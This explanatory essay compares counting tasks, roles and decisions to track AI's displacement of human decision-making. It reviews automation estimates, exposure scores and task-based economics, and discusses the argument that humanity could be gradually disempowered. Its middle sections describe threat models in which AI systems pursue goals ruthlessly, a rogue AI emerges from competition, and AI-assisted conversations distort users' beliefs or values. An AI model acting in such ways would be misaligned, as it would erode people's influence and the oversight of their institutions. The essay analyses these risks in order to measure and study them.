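# Should we count tasks or whole roles to track how far AI displaces human decision-making?

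## Counting tasks, roles or decisions

Computers have taken over parts of people's work for decades, and AI extends this to work that calls for judgment, such as reading medical scans, estimating damage for an insurer or deciding who gets a loan. Economists, statistical agencies and AI companies try to measure how far this has gone, mostly by counting either the tasks that machines can do or the jobs that people hold. Some AI safety researchers argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps. They call this gradual disempowerment, and anyone who counts the wrong unit might miss it.

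Counting tasks rather than whole roles can lower the estimate of jobs at risk by a factor of five. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerization. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the US figure at about 9 percent. Both papers relied on the same 70 expert judgments about what machines could do.

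### From 47 percent to 9

Frey and Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, started from O\*NET, a database that describes US occupations for the Department of Labor. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the task descriptions for 70 occupations and gave each occupation a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do every task in the job, given enough data. They labeled only the occupations they felt sure about. Loan officers, credit analysts and paralegals got a 1, and waiters got a 0.

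That left 632 occupations without a label. For these Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET variables that stood for things machines did badly at the time, among them finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. A classifier (a statistical model that sorts cases into classes) learned how the nine variables related to the labels, then assigned a probability of computerization to all 702 occupations. Some results contradicted the experts' labels. Waiters, for example, had been labeled not automatable but came out at 0.94. Frey and Osborne called anything above 0.7 high risk and added up the people employed in those occupations, which gave the 47 percent. When they tested the classifier on labels they had hidden from it, it scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But that test only checks whether the labels follow a pattern, not whether they were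 right, which couldn't be checked because most of the automation in question had yet to happen.

Arntz and colleagues objected that two people with the same job title often do different work. They used a survey of adult skills in which workers report their own tasks. They matched Frey and Osborne's occupation scores to the US respondents, estimated how the scores varied with the reported tasks and other characteristics, and used that relationship to calculate a separate score for every worker. Because the survey had only coarse job codes, one worker could match several occupation scores, so an iterative procedure gave the most weight to the score that best fitted the worker's answers. They kept the 70 percent cutoff, and 9 percent of US workers scored above it.

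Bookkeeping clerks show why the estimates differ. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98 percent probability of automation, yet Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of these clerks do their work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the figures were 92 and 4 percent. But contact with people may not protect a job. Frey and Osborne pointed out that cashiers' work also needs face-to-face contact, and self-service machines had largely replaced it anyway.

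The cutoff also has a large effect on the count. The occupation scores cluster at the two extremes, while the individual scores are closer to the middle. A bookkeeper whose score falls from 0.98 to 0.65, for example, drops out of the count, though 0.65 is still a considerable risk. A later version of the analysis, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), held other things equal and found that the US figure fell from 38 percent to 9 percent after allowing for different tasks within occupations. So the choice of unit accounts for most of the gap between 9 and 47 percent, and the change of data probably accounts for the rest.

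Osborne and Frey answered their critics in *Automation and the future of work* (2018). They objected that the Mannheim model included sex, education and income, so that a female taxi driver with a PhD would look safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven taxis for decades. The objection is fair, because income is not a task and the 9 percent is not a pure count of tasks. But it probably doesn't vindicate the 47 percent, because an OECD study that left out demographic variables still found only 14 percent of jobs at high risk across its member countries. Osborne and Frey also doubted that tasks vary much within an occupation, but the bookkeepers are evidence against this. Their better point was that firms can simplify the work to suit the machine. Farm laborers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all the farms in rich countries ended up with tractors.

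Both estimates are now out of date. They rest on yes-or-no judgments, one per occupation, that researchers made at a workshop before large language models existed. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-wage, low-skill work, but later research on language models found the most exposure in high-wage jobs that require a degree. The dispute still shows that estimates depend on whether researchers count tasks or whole occupations.

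### One loan, four steps

*Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in Chicago Booth Review in November 2026, revisits a 2016 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. Reading the scan is one part of a job that also involves checking the patient's history, judging urgency, talking to other people and signing the report.

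A task is a unit of work with its own output, such as reading a scan or checking an income record. A role is a bundle of tasks that one person holds and is accountable for. Official statistics count roles as occupations or jobs. Economists such as David Autor and Daron Acemoglu have built formal models that treat work as a set of tasks. A decision is the choice among alternatives that settles an outcome, whoever prepares or signs it, so it differs from both a task and a role.

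The work of loan officers shows the difference clearly. They meet applicants, analyze their finances, approve loans within set limits and refer the rest to management, according to O\*NET OnLine's *Loan Officers*. West Virginia University's *Example Career* also lists compiling credit histories, explaining the types of loan, reviewing agreements and handling complaints. Simplified, the job has four steps: the officer gathers the papers, scores the applicant, approves the loan and signs.

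Software can take over any one of the four without the others. It can fetch the credit history while the officer does everything else. A model can do the scoring while the officer still collects payslips by hand and overrides the score when it looks wrong. An electronic system can sign and send the contract after the officer approves the application. In all three cases, software has taken over a task but the officer still makes the decision.

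Now suppose the bank lets software approve every application above a certain score, and the officer signs whatever it approves. The job title and the payroll stay the same. The officer may be as busy as ever, but no longer decides who gets a loan.

An officer can also keep the task of approving files but stop making the decision, by clicking "approve" on whatever the model recommends. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that this has happened, because a careful officer might check each file and find that the model was right. To distinguish the two cases, the bank could include some files with deliberately wrong scores and see how many the officer catches.

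Task erosion happens when tasks move from people to machines but the role that included them remains. Automation means AI completes a step without human review. Augmentation means a person does or checks the step with AI's help. A bank can move from augmentation to automation by dropping the human check, without changing the model.

### What O\*NET and exposure scores measure

Much of the research on AI and jobs uses O\*NET, so its design affects what researchers can measure. The 2010 version that Frey and Osborne used covered 903 occupations. Labor market analysts supplied the original data, and surveys of workers and occupational experts update it. Each occupation has its own list of tasks, as well as ratings on a common set of variables that let researchers compare a surgeon with a dishwasher. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses version 30.2, which has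 18,796 task statements, each rated for its importance and relevance to the job.

Researchers use these lists to calculate exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The simplest calculation scores each task between 0 and 1 for what AI can do, multiplies the score by the task's weight in the job, and adds up the results. Gupta and Kumar report a widely cited estimate that 80 percent of US workers hold jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those workers had handed any work to AI, or whether they still checked the output.

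Exposure is also a poor guide to who makes decisions. The West Virginia list gives seven duties for loan officers. If the duties were weighted equally and AI could do all of them except approve the loan, exposure would be six sevenths, or 86 percent, but the officer would still decide. Exposure would be only one seventh, or 14 percent, if AI could do just the approval, yet the bank could then remove the officer from the decision altogether. Weighting the tasks by importance would narrow the gap, but the approval would still be counted as one task among seven.

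Gupta and Kumar raise a different objection, that exposure scores treat tasks one at a time and assume a person will still be needed to coordinate them. An AI agent, a system that receives a goal and carries out the steps itself, can do the whole sequence. If such agents did the monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer could catch the errors of fifty agents, a firm would have little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining tasks. The argument is plausible, and it is a reason to track roles again. Their numbers are weaker evidence, because their score depends on adoption curves calibrated from surveys and industry projections. They estimate that 93 percent of the 236 occupations they examined will reach at least moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. Credit analysts and judges score between 0.43 and 0.47, well below the high-risk threshold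 of 0.65 that Gupta and Kumar set.

Job statistics have the opposite weakness, because they count people on payrolls and don't record changes in the work those people do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) acknowledges that technology can change the tasks in an occupation, sometimes dramatically, without affecting employment. Smartphones, for example, probably changed many workplaces but eliminated few jobs. In July 2022, the Bureau published a review of occupations that writers on automation had often predicted would disappear, and found little sign that job losses were speeding up. One reason it gave was that firms often respond to labor-saving technology by redefining the tasks in existing jobs. This is reassuring about employment, but it doesn't show which decisions the people in those jobs still make.

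### Unit and pace

People who argue about tasks and roles are often arguing about speed as well. It is tempting to assume that tasks go slowly and roles go suddenly, but the unit and the pace are separate questions, and all four combinations occur or easily could:

- Tasks, gradually: radiologists adopt one imaging tool after another and keep their jobs.
- Tasks, suddenly: a bank moves all its loan scoring to a model over a weekend and keeps its loan officers.
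- Roles, gradually: the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 3.9 percent fewer credit analysts in 2033 than in 2023.
- Roles, suddenly: employment of photographic process workers fell by two thirds in ten years, from 86,300 in 2004 to 28,800 in 2014.

The 47 percent figure shows how easily the two questions are confused. In 2018 Osborne and Frey objected that their study had said nothing about the pace of automation. Their original paper did decline to forecast how many jobs would be lost, but it also suggested "perhaps a decade or two" and invited readers to treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, so it is understandable that some took it for a forecast. Official projections also involve an assumption about pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will keep advancing at about its past rate, and its methods are not designed to capture extremely rapid change. Its projection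 that office and administrative jobs will fall by 3.9 percent between 2024 and 2034, or about 762,000 positions, is therefore based on the assumption that nothing very abrupt will happen.

"Sudden" can refer to two events. A capability jump is a large, sudden rise in what AI systems can do. A reorganization jump is a sudden change in how people and machines divide the work, which may follow a small gain in capability.

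Self-driving vehicles are an example of technical capability advancing faster than its adoption at work. In 2004 two economists doubted that anyone could write rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. In 2010 Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne gave drivers of heavy trucks a 79 percent probability of computerization, but the number of those drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The Bureau says regulation and safety concerns have slowed the technology's adoption.

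By contrast, photo processing collapsed as an occupation after the arrival of digital cameras, which the Bureau describes as an improvement on an existing technology with a clear route into shops and homes. The example is imperfect because customers stopped needing much of the work, and no machine took over the decisions. A closer example would be a bank where a small improvement in a scoring model, from 97 to 97.5 percent accuracy, is enough for managers to stop paying for human review, removing an entire layer of checking.

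### Four questions for each case

Telephone exchanges, cockpits and welfare offices have little in common, but the same four questions can be put to each of them.

An account of a transfer of decisions to a machine should say whether a task, a role or a decision moved, because "the machine took over" could mean any of them. It should also say which count would have shown the change, since a tally of tasks, a tally of jobs and a record of who decides can each stay flat while another moves. It should record who noticed the change and when. A trade union may see it years before a statistical office does, and the people subject to the decisions may learn of it before either. Finally, the account should say what brought oversight, which here means the ability of regulators, courts, managers or the public to notice a transfer of decisions, examine it and reverse it. All three parts matter. If a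 bank discovers that its officers have stopped deciding, but has already let go of everyone who knew how to assess a loan, it can notice and examine the change but not undo it.

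## The argument that human influence can erode without a jump in AI capability

If one bank lets software decide who gets a loan while its officers still sign the papers, customers can go to another bank and a regulator can step in. The argument for gradual disempowerment concerns a world in which most institutions, including the regulator, have made the same change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that January in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the machine learning conference ICML published a version the same year as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. An existential risk is one that threatens to kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

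Earlier work on such risks mostly imagined an AI system that suddenly seizes power. In this scenario, people can lose influence without any system scheming or becoming much more capable overnight, if AI keeps improving at work people now do and organizations keep choosing it over people. Slow progress therefore wouldn't be enough to keep people in charge, though the argument doesn't depend on progress being slow. About a year later, in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, one of the co-authors thought it likely that competition would drive people to hand over power and to race recklessly toward superintelligence at the same time, with a rogue AI emerging from the race.

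### Six claims

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by a nonprofit that gives career advice, reduces the paper to six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well.
2. Several things keep them that way. People vote and choose what to buy, and the systems also need human labor and thought.
3. A system that relies on AI in place of people will serve people less well.
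4. AI may win key positions partly because it pursues the goals it receives more ruthlessly than a person would, which makes the system serve people even worse.
5. When one system drifts away from human interests, others become likelier to follow, because rich companies, for example, can sway governments.
6. People could lose their influence over all these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

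People have become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived under these systems. This is enough for the argument, though the opening claim may sound generous given wars and pollution.

Human influence over institutions depends mostly on their need for human labor and thought. People also steer institutions deliberately by voting and shopping, but nobody designed the influence that comes from being needed. A state that wants roads, hospitals and an army has to keep a great many people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative, whatever its rulers think of them. Each time an organization replaces a person with AI, it weakens that influence a little, and the manager who does it has no reason to consider this effect. According to the *Ten different ways* post, the main argument is that companies and governments don't intrinsically care about anyone, but pursue profits, GDP or national security,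 which at present they need people to achieve.

An institution may keep serving people it no longer needs. Rich democracies look after pensioners, whose labor they mostly do without, because pensioners vote and because younger people expect to grow old. But pensioners live among workers, who pay for the pensions and could cause disruption if the payments stopped. Nobody knows whether votes alone would make a government keep serving people if it needed almost nobody's labor.

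### Taxes, soldiers and oil

Kulveit and colleagues use tax revenue to show how a state's dependence on its people gives it a reason to serve them. Governments rely largely on taxes on what people earn and spend, so they have a reason to keep people healthy and employable, and to avoid driving them abroad or into revolt. If a few companies running AI systems came to pay most of the taxes, the government would have more reason to please those companies and less to please anyone else.

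Something similar has already happened without AI. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from oil or another resource. Such a government can pay its officials and police without asking the public for much money, so it has less need to give the public a say. Norway complicates the comparison because it has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. It was a democracy long before it found the oil, and today's democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before AI could replace most human work. That is somewhat reassuring, but Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, offices and oil platforms. Oil made the state less dependent on its citizens for revenue, while the argument here concerns AI reducing nearly all the ways a state depends on them.

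The paper's other example is the security forces. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police to obey, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbors. Automated forces would remove that check. A count of roles might show this change if the government dismissed its soldiers, but it would not if the government kept them and had machines do the patrols, the surveillance and the choice of targets.

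For taxes, the most direct sign would be the share of revenue that comes from wages. Job counts would help too, since people who lose their jobs stop paying income tax.

### Why people might not resist

The 80,000 Hours profile starts with early adopters to explain how people could let all this happen while the AI does what they tell it. A financial firm's trading system beats the human traders at other firms, and a politician wins an election with the help of AI advisers. These people gain power without losing any that they can see, and their rivals copy them.

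Taking back decisions from AI can be hard. For example, a company's board overrules its AI on strategy, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better plan. Officials want to change a public service but don't understand the systems running it well enough to do so. No one chose this result, although each step towards it made sense for the person who took it.

Distrust may not slow delegation to AI much either. The *Ten different ways* post compares AI to a button that pays whoever presses it a million dollars but warms the planet for everyone by a fraction of a degree. The post also argues that competition can force people to delegate to a sufficiently skilled AI system even if they don't trust it.

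People usually use one institution to correct another. Voters make governments regulate companies, for instance, and journalists expose governments. The paper's fifth claim is that AI could weaken these institutions together. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying, while AI-made media influence what voters want. This is probably the most important claim for judging whether people could resist, because a society with one healthy institution might still use it to repair the others.

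*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to explain how human influence over a government would erode. Once AI systems allocate resources according to whatever is attracting attention, human deliberation looks slow and costly, so institutions cut it. People then lose the ability to deliberate, and after that they can't contest what the systems do. This chain is specific enough to check, but the paper presents each link as if it followed from the one before. A government could break the chain early by keeping human deliberation despite its cost, as courts do now. People who share the worry also dispute the link about lost ability. One co-author on the *Ten different ways* post still doesn't see why losing skills would lead to total disempowerment.

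People might also keep their influence by owning the machines and living on the returns. That would work only as long as governments enforced the owners' claims, so people would depend more on the state at a time when it had less need of its citizens. It would also do little for people who own nothing. Another possibility is that AI itself might help by warning people what they were about to give up. 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons to think the problem will solve itself, and says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

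### Decisive and accumulative risk

A year before the disempowerment paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is one of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or wrecks its potential. The stock example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A risk is accumulative if smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

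In a decisive scenario, the disruption starts with a single superintelligence, whose reach lets the disruption spread everywhere at once and accelerate in one direction. Accumulative scenarios start with many AI systems, each doing local damage. The damage spreads through particular clusters, such as finance or the media, and damage in each cluster then worsens damage in the others. Society recovers from some setbacks but becomes more fragile overall.

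Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate, household devices are insecure, and surveillance is everywhere. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, and distrusted governments can't coordinate a response. Labor statisticians would have seen the job losses years before the blackout, but it would have been harder to see how those losses were combining with the disinformation and the insecure devices.

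Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual build-up, but their account doesn't require a collapse. The economy could keep growing and basic services could keep working, yet people could find in the end that their preferences have little effect on what happens. A monitoring system built to detect an approaching breakdown might therefore miss this loss of influence.

Kasirzadeh also argues that the two kinds of risk need different oversight. Decisive risks need central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. Accumulative risks need many monitoring bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. These bodies would have to recognize when the damage was nearing a critical threshold, but Kasirzadeh does not say where such thresholds lie.

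### What the authors would measure

Kulveit and colleagues also propose monitoring. Their measures include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, which bears on whether people can still follow what their institutions do. None of these four measures counts tasks or roles.

AI's share of GDP is the easiest measure to misread. It would rise if AI replaced office workers, but also if AI created new products that put nobody out of work. It could stay small even if AI took over important decisions, because software can approve a loan at very little cost, however important the approval is to the bank or the applicant.

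The fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI is the closest measure of what the argument is about, but also the hardest to collect. If a board discusses an AI-written strategy for an hour and then adopts it unchanged, somebody has to judge whether AI "mainly" made the decision, and the minutes won't be enough to tell. "Major" is also hard to apply, because no single loan is a major decision for a large bank, even though loans together make up most of what the bank decides.

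Unsupervised spending should be easier to track because payments leave records, but a company could reduce the figure to zero by having an employee click "approve" on every payment. Tracking the complexity of legislation rests on the idea that people can't steer laws they can't understand without AI. But laws were growing more complicated long before AI, so a rise in complexity would need other evidence to support it. RAND's proposal approaches the same difficulty by counting the people whose agreement a decision requires.

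Job counts could still give an early warning of the economic part of this erosion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes gradual loss of control as a path from widely capable AI, through the displacement of human labor, to people who can't afford what they need to live. Employment statistics would show the displacement quite clearly.

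*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, objects that figures for AI adoption don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone writes code with AI, programmers may simply be getting more of what they want. The objection is right about nearly all such figures, especially AI's share of GDP. It has less force against the measure of corporate decisions, which at least records who chose, though a company might happily leave some choices to a machine and be able to take them back at any time.

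The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI. A person might count as more disempowered if they say they are, if they can no longer predict what a system will do, or if they approve whatever it recommends. An organization can check for the last of these by planting errors, as the bank could with its loan officers. One reader replied that planted errors would catch inattentive reviewers but not institutions that, for fear of legal liability, ignore what a reviewer flags or respond too slowly.

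In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made a serious attempt to draw the distinction that adoption figures miss. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the disempowerment paper. The team used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for ones that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill isn't enough to count under this definition. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars hasn't lost any power that matters here. Deferring to advice doesn't always count either.

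Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some milder-looking cases, people asked for romantic messages word for word, appeared to send them as written, and sometimes later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings mostly measure what a conversation could lead to, because the researchers seldom saw what people did afterwards. They also cover individuals in single chats, not society-wide changes such as a government no longer needing its taxpayers. But the study shows that researchers can measure the effect of AI use separately from the amount of use.

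### Slow change and unnoticed change

People who retell the argument often assume that a gradual loss of control would go unnoticed, which doesn't follow from its being slow. *Human empowerment in an AI society* says that we can lose control of our civilization "slowly and quietly". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects subtle losses of control that people might not notice before they have ceded authority, although it hopes that long-running studies could eventually detect them.

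Kasirzadeh's own comparisons, the rise in greenhouse gases and the build-up of nuclear weapons, support the opposite view. Both were gradual. Scientists have measured the carbon dioxide in the air for decades, and governments closely counted each other's missiles, but it was difficult to get anyone to stop the increases.

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made much the same point in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could "see what's happening", but most of the new wealth went to other people. Duvenaud's other example is the monarchy, which went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. That took centuries and involved open conflict, and kings knew that Parliament was taking their powers. Charles I was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country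 in 1688.

One better reason to expect people to notice late is that the early signs look like success, as they did to the firm with the winning trading system. Sharma and colleagues found a small-scale version of this in feedback from Claude's users, who gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If people like an interaction that takes judgment away from them, asking how they feel about it won't reveal much. However, the same feedback data showed such conversations becoming more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers aren't sure why, and a change in who sends feedback might explain it. Still, because they were looking, they were able to detect a gradual increase within about a year.

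Gradual erosion can also go unnoticed because monitoring is split up. Kasirzadeh argues that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave blind spots between them in which dangers can build up. A labor office that sees jobs disappear and an election regulator that sees AI-written propaganda may each judge the problem manageable. When change is slow, no obvious event prompts them to compare their findings. A warning system triggered only by a sudden jump in some measure would miss the whole process.

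Slow change can also end abruptly. Chin cites the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US stock indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. One large sell order and the algorithms that reacted to it set off the fall, but traders had spent years openly handing their work to algorithms. Chin acknowledges that the precedent is limited, since prices recovered and nobody lost their autonomy.

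Whether the change can be undone probably matters more than when people notice it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only the present. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining influence. It adds that depending on AI doesn't necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment, and that formal authority could outlast real influence. A parliament might still pass every law but have nobody left who could write one without AI. The sections on telephone operators, airline cockpits and Robodebt look at how quickly people noticed real transfers of work and whether they could reverse them.

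### Would society sit still?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticizes the weakest part of the argument, its assumptions about how people behave. Jedlička examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues and finds that feedback in them only makes things worse. When AI weakens one institution, the next becomes easier to weaken. Hardly anyone in these scenarios strikes, riots, founds a party or bans anything, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition.

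History gives reason to expect resistance to a gradual loss of human influence. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun, with hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the screenwriters' union bargaining over AI in 2023. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, whereas the gradual scenarios assume a fairly uniform spread. People may also react before the technology arrives. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and a public that believes superintelligence is coming could act strongly enough to stop it. Jedlička calls this kind of break from the gradual trend a "social singularity".

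This is a real gap in the argument, and competition doesn't fill it, because competition explains why companies adopt AI but explains little about what everyone else does. But Jedlička overstates how passive the people in the scenario are. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt and expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold it off, which is at least part of a mechanism. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become something like full-time activists, since people living on a state income could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more. The people in that future are angry, politically active and aware of what is happening, but they have little to bargain with.

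The critique doesn't specify when resistance would prevail, and it allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest broke out. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The historical cases are therefore good evidence that people notice when machines threaten their livelihoods, but weaker evidence that they can do much about it.

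They are also nearly all cases in which people stood to lose their work. A union has an obvious reason to fight layoffs, and Jedlička remarks that it matters less whether AI caused them than whether the public thinks it did. A loan officer who keeps the job but no longer decides anything has much less reason to strike, so public anger may reflect how many roles are lost but not how many decisions AI takes over. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about what keeps institutions serving people, strikes lose force as fast as workers become unnecessary, and the resistance Jedlička expects would have to come while employers and governments still depended on the people resisting.

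## What a count of tasks shows in the economics of Autor and Acemoglu

Economists studied how tasks pass from people to machines long before large language models existed. Their results give a rough idea of how much change we miss by counting jobs. But economists usually weight tasks by cost, and a task that costs little can still determine who gets a loan.

### Same job title, different work

By the 1990s, economists knew that industries with more computers also employed more graduates, but they disagreed about why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for an explanation in the tasks computers perform. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in record-keeping, calculation or repetitive assembly. A task was nonroutine if nobody understood it well enough to write down the rules, even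 if people found it easy. Their examples included medical diagnosis, legal writing, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check. They expected cheaper computers to replace people at routine tasks and to make people more valuable at solving problems and dealing with others.

AI has since learned several of the nonroutine tasks from examples, without anyone writing the rules. The old boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks is therefore a poor guide to which tasks people will keep, but measuring change inside occupations is still useful.

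The data came from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O\*NET. Government examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed jobs on 44 dimensions. Autor and colleagues used five of these ratings to measure different kinds of task, such as finger dexterity for routine manual work and responsibility for "direction, control, and planning" for nonroutine work with other people. They combined the ratings with employment data for 1960 to 1998 and expressed each as a percentile of its 1960 distribution, so each measure averaged 50 in 1960.

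Routine work can decline because people leave routine occupations or because the occupations themselves change, but job statistics show only the first kind of decline. To measure change within occupations, Autor and colleagues compared the dictionary's 1977 and 1991 editions. They use secretaries as an example of how much a job can change while keeping its name. In 1976 a government career guide described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 the guide's description included training new staff, doing research on the internet and taking on responsibilities once reserved for managers and professionals.

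Between 1980 and 1998, routine cognitive work fell by about 7.0 percentile points per decade. Movement between occupations accounted for 4.3 points and change within them for 2.8, so a count of roles would have missed roughly 39 percent of the decline. The split is approximate because the figure for change within occupations covers 1977 to 1991. That figure may also be too low, because Autor and colleagues assumed that an occupation hadn't changed if the examiners hadn't revised its entry.

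Computers probably caused much of this. When computer use rose ten percentage points more in one occupation than in another, routine cognitive work fell about 1.8 points more per decade in the first occupation. Adjusting for changes in the mix of education and sex within each occupation made little difference.

The paper's better-known figure needs more caution. According to the abstract, task changes within "nominally identical occupations" account for almost half of the effect of computers on demand for college-educated workers. In the detailed results, the share is just under 40 percent. Computerization is predicted to have raised these workers' share of employment by 3.65 percentage points per decade between 1980 and 1998, with 1.44 points coming from change within occupations. In the 2001 working paper, the within-occupation share was more than half. All these figures are predictions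 based on the spread of computers. The changes that examiners recorded within occupations added nothing, on net, to demand for college-educated workers, because analytic work within occupations also declined slightly. There is therefore good evidence that routine work shrank within occupations, but weaker evidence that this raised demand for college-educated workers.

Secretaries and their employers knew that the work was changing. The national figures came much later, because the examiners took 14 years to revise the dictionary and the analysis of the revision appeared 12 years after that. No regulator was watching for the change, and there may have been little need for one. The rating for direction, control and planning is the closest thing in the data to a measure of decision-making. Its average rose from about the 51st percentile in 1970 to the 62nd in 1998. People gave up routine tasks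 while moving into jobs with more responsibility.

This precedent is encouraging, but the rating only describes what jobs require of people. A bank that hired more managers would raise the rating even if credit-scoring software had started to decide who got a loan.

### Machines, wages and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a general model of automation on the same idea. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews this model. To make a car, for example, a firm has to design it, buy parts, and assemble and weld them. In the model, the firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply.

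In the simplest version, tasks lie on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do everything up to a point *I*, and people do everything beyond it. If every task receives the same fixed share of spending, labor's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do:

labor share = *N* − *I*

Total wages are that share of output *Y*, so with *L* workers the average wage is

wage = (*N* − *I*) × *Y* / *L*

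Automation raises *I*, which leaves people with fewer tasks and pushes the wage down (the displacement effect). It also pushes the wage up, because machines do the automated tasks more cheaply and output per worker rises (the productivity effect). New tasks for people, such as writing software once computers existed, raise *N* and restore some of labor's share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

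Suppose people do 60 percent of tasks and machines take over another 5 percent of the total. Labor's share falls to 55 percent, and output per worker has to rise by about 9 percent to keep wages where they were. If it rises by only 1.5 percent, wages fall by about 7 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it displaces workers but saves little money. New tasks amounting to 5 percent of the total would bring labor's share back to 60 percent.

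Spending on a task usually changes when the task gets cheaper, and the full model allows for this. For a single firm with one kind of worker, Restrepo's formula reduces to

proportional change in labor share ≈ −*d* + (1 − λ) × *s* × *d* × π

Here *d* is the fraction of the workers' tasks that machines take over, *s* is the labor share beforehand, π is the cost saving on those tasks, and λ measures how easily the firm can use more of one task in place of another. With *d* at 10 percent, *s* at 60 percent, π at 30 percent and λ at 0.5, the labor share changes by −0.10 + 0.009, or about −9 percent, which takes it from 60 percent to about 54.5 percent. The correction for cheaper tasks is small in this example, and Restrepo shows that displacement outweighs it for any value of λ.

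Statistical offices already publish the labor share, so it is a convenient measure for anyone worried that governments will no longer depend on taxing wages. But it would stay flat if new tasks arrived as fast as machines took over old ones, even if people had given up important work. It also changes for reasons unrelated to automation, such as shifts in competition between firms.

Headcounts at the firms that automate can be even more misleading. Restrepo reports that these firms tend to increase both sales and employment relative to their competitors. The model predicts this, since lower costs win customers. A firm can therefore automate tasks and hire more people in the same year, while any job losses occur at its rivals.

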